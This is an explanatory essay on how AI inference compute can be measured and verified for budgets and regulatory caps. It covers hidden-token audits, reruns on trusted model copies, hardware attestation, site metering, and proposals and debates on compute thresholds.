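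A dollar budget covers the most, but the same amount of money can buy very different amounts of computation. Twenty dollars pays for an hour on eight H100s, which perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs at 40% utilization. At $25 per million tokens, it also pays for 800,000 output tokens. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about a seventieth as many. An agent with a dollar cap can therefore do far more arithmetic by running experiments on GPUs than by generating tokens. That is acceptable if the cap is meant to control spending. Limiting computation would require a FLOP cap that covers the GPUs as well as the model, and a separate limit on processor time for work that FLOPs don't measure.

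## Checking a provider's count: hidden tokens and hardware attestation

A shared ledger adds up whatever counts it receives, and for commercial models those counts come from the provider, which also bills the customer. The customer may never see most of the tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a reasoning model returned a 326-token answer and the bill included another 2,624 tokens for reasoning.

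A customer worries that the provider will overstate the count. A government that wants to limit computation worries that the provider will understate it, because a provider near the limit gains by doing so.

### Why a provider might overstate

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out that under pay-per-token pricing, an invented token is pure profit, because the provider bills for the tokens it reports but only incurs costs for those the model generates. It adds that competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport. If an honest provider charges $25 per million tokens, a dishonest rival can advertise $20, report 25% more tokens, and earn the same amount per answer while attracting more customers.

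Even when customers can see the text, a provider can exaggerate the count by claiming that the model split the text into more tokens than it did. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* considers a provider that must also publish each token's probability, so that customers can reject implausible splits. Customers can't make this check when the reasoning is hidden. Finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. But a provider can still overcharge with a simple program that splits a few tokens and then checks whether the result is plausible. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the overcharge reached 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens.

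*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) tested ten resellers of other companies' models. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens, while OpenAI's own service reported about 201,000 for the same prompts. The reseller's bill matched its count, so checking the arithmetic can't show whether its answers were longer or its count was wrong.

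Some resellers also seemed to deliver a different model from the one they sold. A classifier identified 97% of the official service's responses as coming from GPT-5, but only 13% of one reseller's. If a reseller substitutes a smaller model, even an accurate token count leads the customer to overestimate the computation used.

### Auditing reasoning the customer can't see

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that lets the provider keep its reasoning text secret. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then converts every token and block into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning), using a model that the auditor chooses. It combines the embeddings into a hash tree, which reduces them to one short code, and sends the code to the auditor. If the provider later changes, adds or removes an embedding, the code no longer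 matches.

When a customer requests an audit, the auditor asks for a random sample of the embeddings and checks them against the code. This confirms that the provider committed to as many tokens as it billed. To detect filler, two small neural networks then estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and continues until the evidence is good enough or every block has been checked.

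CoIn works best against gross fraud. When the provider added three fabricated tokens for every real one, the better version of the audit detected 94.7% of cases on average. When it added one for every ten, detection fell to 40.1%. The networks also wrongly classified 12% of genuine blocks as irrelevant to the answer and 17% of genuine token samples as out of place in their block. Real reasoning includes dead ends, which can look like filler. Checking more blocks gives an honest provider more chances to pass, but reveals more of its reasoning. In one configuration, an honest provider had to expose 38% of its blocks on average.

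The audit needs a trusted auditor and a provider that agrees to take part. The provider also has to commit to the reasoning its model actually produced. The hash tree can't verify that it did, because the tree only prevents changes after the commitment.

Other audits need less from the provider. The paper on reasoning-length estimation predicts how much reasoning a question and its answer should have taken, and compares the prediction with the bill. The prediction needs a wide margin because a model can reach the same answer after a short or a long search. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) describe another audit in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, in which a trusted third party sends queries one at a time and accumulates statistical evidence of misreported counts.

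*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inflated counts can pass all three audits because each relies on evidence the provider controls. It proposes hardware attestation, cryptographic proof or a rerun by a third party as the remedy.

A provider that counts tokens accurately can still inflate a bill by making the model write more than the customer needs. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that hidden interventions could make answers more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. An agent with a token cap would then use up its budget on padding.

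Chen and colleagues' audit sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. If the provider has already lengthened its answers, the request makes little difference. With 20 questions, the audit flagged providers 85.1% of the time, averaged over providers that tampered with anything from none to all of their answers. False alarms averaged under 2%. The audit flagged seven of 15 third-party services, but they caution that this doesn't prove deliberate inflation, because they couldn't see how those services worked.

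### Limits on running systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed limits on computation to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He would limit training a model to a total of 10²⁷ FLOPs and running systems to a rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. About 100,000 H100s working at their peak would reach the second limit. One copy of Llama 3 70B that generates 70 tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the limit would allow some 10 million copies at once.

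A limit on the rate of computation doesn't cap the total used for a task. At the maximum rate, a system would take 28 hours to use 10²⁵ FLOPs. At a tenth of that rate, it would take nearly 12 days to use the same amount, and it would comply with the rule throughout. Slowing a system down gives people more time to notice and react, but limiting the total also requires a time limit or a separate cap in FLOPs.

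Aguirre's accounting rule counts much of the work by tools and subagents that a token count misses. It includes every computation whose result could have changed the output, going back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. For a single model running steadily, he approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster. That works for a cluster devoted to one project, but for a commercial service an authority would still have to decide whether millions of unrelated conversations count as one system.

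Laws have mostly set thresholds for training instead. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that additional inference computation could undermine this approach. By his rule of thumb, ten times the inference computation improves a model about as much as five times (10^0.7) the training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs and given 10,000 times the usual inference computation could then perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷.

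Ord doubts that adding inference to the threshold would solve the problem. A training threshold identifies models that could be dangerous, while a combined threshold would depend on how somebody uses a model, so the same model could fall under the rule for one task but not for another. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that are later trained to make good use of long reasoning, but expects this rule to be more complicated and less clear-cut.

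Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replied in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote as a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and oversight of those above 10²², though his paper doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. In the published scores he compared, extra inference always brought diminishing returns, and models with more training computation scored higher at every inference budget. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful, although they should allow for what inference can add.

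Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is less certain than it appears. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, and those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders.

The factor is smaller still in FLOPs. Under standard scaling rules, a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about a third of the parameters, so it uses about a third of the FLOPs per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the FLOPs. This estimate is rough because real models often depart from those rules, but it suggests that counting tokens overstates how much inference computation it takes to substitute for training.

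Inference can also become part of training. Ord describes a cycle in which a model reasons at length to produce good examples, and a new model trains on them and then repeats the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss because the cost of producing such examples is falling quickly. The purpose of the computation therefore matters to an authority, since the same tokens might answer a customer or train the next model.

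### Rerunning a sample of answers

The most direct way to check a recorded answer is to run it through a trusted copy of the model. For each answer, the provider keeps the full prompt, all generated tokens, including hidden ones, and the random numbers used to choose among likely tokens. Before it knows which records the auditor will check, the provider sends the auditor a code that would expose any later change to them. The auditor then picks some records at random and runs each prompt and answer together through the trusted copy. This gives the model's probabilities at every position, so the auditor can test whether the model would have chosen the recorded tokens.

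The trusted copy's results won't match the provider's perfectly, because chips round intermediate values and the rounding depends on the hardware and on the other requests in the batch. A tiny difference can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Two methods from 2025 account for this. TOPLOC compares a compact record of the model's internal values with the trusted copy's values and allows small deviations. DiFR reuses the original random numbers and measures how far each recorded token is from the trusted copy's choice.

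Checking an answer takes less chip time than generating it because models process existing text faster than they generate new text. The trusted copy could process the 10,000-token answer from Llama 3 70B in 2.8 chip-seconds, compared with 9.3 to generate it. If the auditor checks 1% of answers, this adds about 0.3% to the provider's chip time.

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the provider falsified a single record out of a million, the chance would be 0.03%. An authority looking for one enormous task should therefore sample in proportion to length, so that a record with a thousand times as many tokens is a thousand times as likely to be selected. This works only if the provider hasn't understated the length in the record.

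The auditor also needs the exact prompt, including any instructions the provider adds. Chen and colleagues tested an older method that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy, without access to these instructions. It wrongly flagged about 5% of honest services that added no instructions. When the service added only "You are a helpful assistant", the false-positive rate rose to 37% on average, and to 97% for one model.

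A successful rerun shows that the stated model could have produced the recorded tokens from the recorded prompt. The auditor can then calculate the nominal FLOPs from the architecture. If the provider had secretly run extra loops, the internal values would normally differ from the trusted copy's. But a rerun can't reveal answers that the provider generated and discarded, or requests that it never recorded.

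Anyone can rerun an open model. For a closed one, the provider has to give an auditor access to the weights or set up a trusted copy that the auditor controls. Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, has used it to check text that untrusted outside contributors' machines generated for a training run. The company could do this because it had the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

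### Attestation by the hardware

With attestation, the auditor relies on a signed statement from the machine that did the work. This requires confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or change. The processor also holds a secret key for signing statements.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe the steps:

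1. The auditor approves a program and records its measurement, a code calculated from the program's contents.
2. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old statement.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links the random number, the program's measurement, the model's description and a new signing key.
4. For each call, the program signs the input, the output and the state of the system before and after.
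5. The auditor checks the signatures and that each call starts from the state in which an earlier one ended. Otherwise the operator could return the system to an old state and leave out some of the work.

If the approved program counts the tokens the model generates, the auditor learns the total without seeing the hidden text. The program could also count loops or active experts. To measure elapsed time, it needs a clock that the operator can't adjust.

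Du and colleagues built this into TokenProv, a prototype that checks a whole bill. The customer signs a request that limits tokens, attempts and spending. Both sides sign each handover of a call, from the agent's software to a reseller and from the reseller to a provider. The provider issues a receipt for each call, backed by attestation or a cryptographic proof. The auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the total. If a reseller submits one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another, the matching fails even though each receipt is valid by itself.

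In tests with five models, TokenProv handled 94–107% as many requests as an ordinary system, a difference within or close to normal variation. It added 54–66 milliseconds of processing per request. These figures are for signed receipts only and exclude the overhead of attestation. In a separate test of eight calls, proofs of limited scope took 1.2 seconds when the provider produced them immediately. Postponing them until an audit reduced the delay to 9 milliseconds, but the provider must still produce the proof for any call the auditor selects.

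Attestation slows a system down mainly by encrypting the data that enters and leaves the protected area. This should matter less for large models, which do more computation per token.

The main weakness of hardware attestation is that the operator owns the machine. Security researchers have repeatedly used physical access to extract secrets from protected processors, and someone with a stolen key can sign false statements. The auditor must also trust the company that made the chip. A signature proves which program ran, so it will be valid even if a mistake in that program's counting rule makes the count wrong.

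Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support confidential computing, and cloud companies rent them out with this feature. Customers mostly use it to protect their data. Providers would need to adopt a common program to base token billing on it, and TokenProv is so far a research prototype.

For an authority, attestation has the same gap as a rerun because it covers only the calls that went through the approved program. An operator can hide a task by running it on a machine that produces no attestations.

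### Metering the site

To find computation that nobody declared, an inspector has to start from the machines. The inspector first makes a list of the chips at a site and then measures how long they run, how much power they use, or how much data passes between them. At the chips' peak rate, the running time gives an upper limit on the arithmetic. For 1,000 H100s in one day, this is

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10²² FLOPs.

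The inspector then compares this with the work the operator declared. If the chips spent the day generating text at 17% utilization, the declared total would be about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The other 83% of the arithmetic capacity could have been idle while the chips waited for memory, or some of it could have been used for an undeclared task. An on-chip counter of arithmetic operations would reduce this uncertainty, but the inspector would have to make sure that nobody could tamper with it.

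Power is easier to measure from outside. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so a site at Aguirre's limit would need about 70 megawatts for its chips alone, which is hard to hide. A power meter shows that chips are busy but indicates FLOPs only roughly, because fetching weights also uses power. Ord adds that inference is easier than training to spread across many smaller sites, which would make each one harder to notice.

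Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference. Training a large model needs very fast connections between many chips, while separate copies of a model can answer questions with little communication between them. But traffic leaving the data center is almost no help in measuring hidden reasoning. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes of text, whether or not the model generated ten million reasoning tokens first.

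Cloud companies already record how long customers use their chips, since they charge for it. Aguirre's plan would go further and require clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, to request regular permission from a remote authority. A chip would receive a licence for a set amount of time, FLOPs or tokens, and would stop when the licence ran out. IBM and Intel have sold processors with features that they can unlock remotely, so parts of the mechanism exist. An authority would still have to find unregistered chips and protect the licensing system from attackers trying to switch off other people's machines.

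### What each method can certify

Reruns and attestation confirm work that the provider has declared, so they suit a customer who fears an inflated bill. Site meters give an upper bound on the total work, declared or not, so they are more useful to an authority that fears the provider is underreporting. The table lists what each method can establish in each of the four units.

| Method | Tokens | FLOPs | Elapsed time | Dollars |
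|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of hidden text, such as CoIn | a probable judgement on the count | no | no | only by applying prices to the token count |
| Rerun on a trusted copy | yes, for recorded answers | nominal FLOPs, if the auditor knows the architecture | no | the correct charge, from tokens and listed prices |
| Attestation | yes, for calls through the approved program | yes, if the program counts them | yes, with a trusted clock | the correct charge, from tokens and listed prices |
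| Site metering | no | an upper limit for the site | chip-hours for the site | the rental value of those chip-hours |

A customer can time the response without any of these methods, but an authority can't rely on the times customers report, since the customer may be the one trying to avoid the cap.

Combining attestation with metering can limit how much work a provider hides. If attested calls account for most of the chip time at a metered site, little time remains for anything else. This check requires a good estimate of how fast the machines should run, and an operator could exploit any error in that estimate by claiming poor efficiency and using the spare capacity for hidden work.

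### Connecting the computation to a task

All of these methods measure calls or chips, while an inference budget applies to a task. Suppose an inspector has proved that eight H100s ran Llama 3 70B for an hour and served 122 users at a time. The proof wouldn't show whether those users were asking separate questions or were agents working on one problem.

TokenProv comes closest to solving this, because it links every call to a signed request. It works for a customer who wants to know the full cost of a task, since that customer has good reason to put all the calls under one request. But someone trying to evade a cap has reason to split the task up. If the cap is 10¹⁸ FLOPs per task and a project needs 10²⁰, the user can sign 100 separate requests, all with genuine signatures and receipts, and carry the results from each to the next.

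Under Aguirre's rule, those 100 requests would count together, since the result of each could change the final output. But to apply the rule, an inspector would have to follow text from one request to another. A provider could search its records for answers that reappear in later prompts, though this would give its customers less privacy. The search would fail if the user paraphrased the text or moved to another provider. Under the rule, the count also ends where a person has significantly changed the input, so a user who revised the plan between requests could argue that each was a new task.

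The problem is harder inside an AI company, because the company is both the operator and the user. It decides where one task ends and another begins, and whether to label a batch of generated text as research, product testing or training data. An inspector can't check those labels with meters and signatures, and would need the company's experiment records and access to the staff who ran the work.
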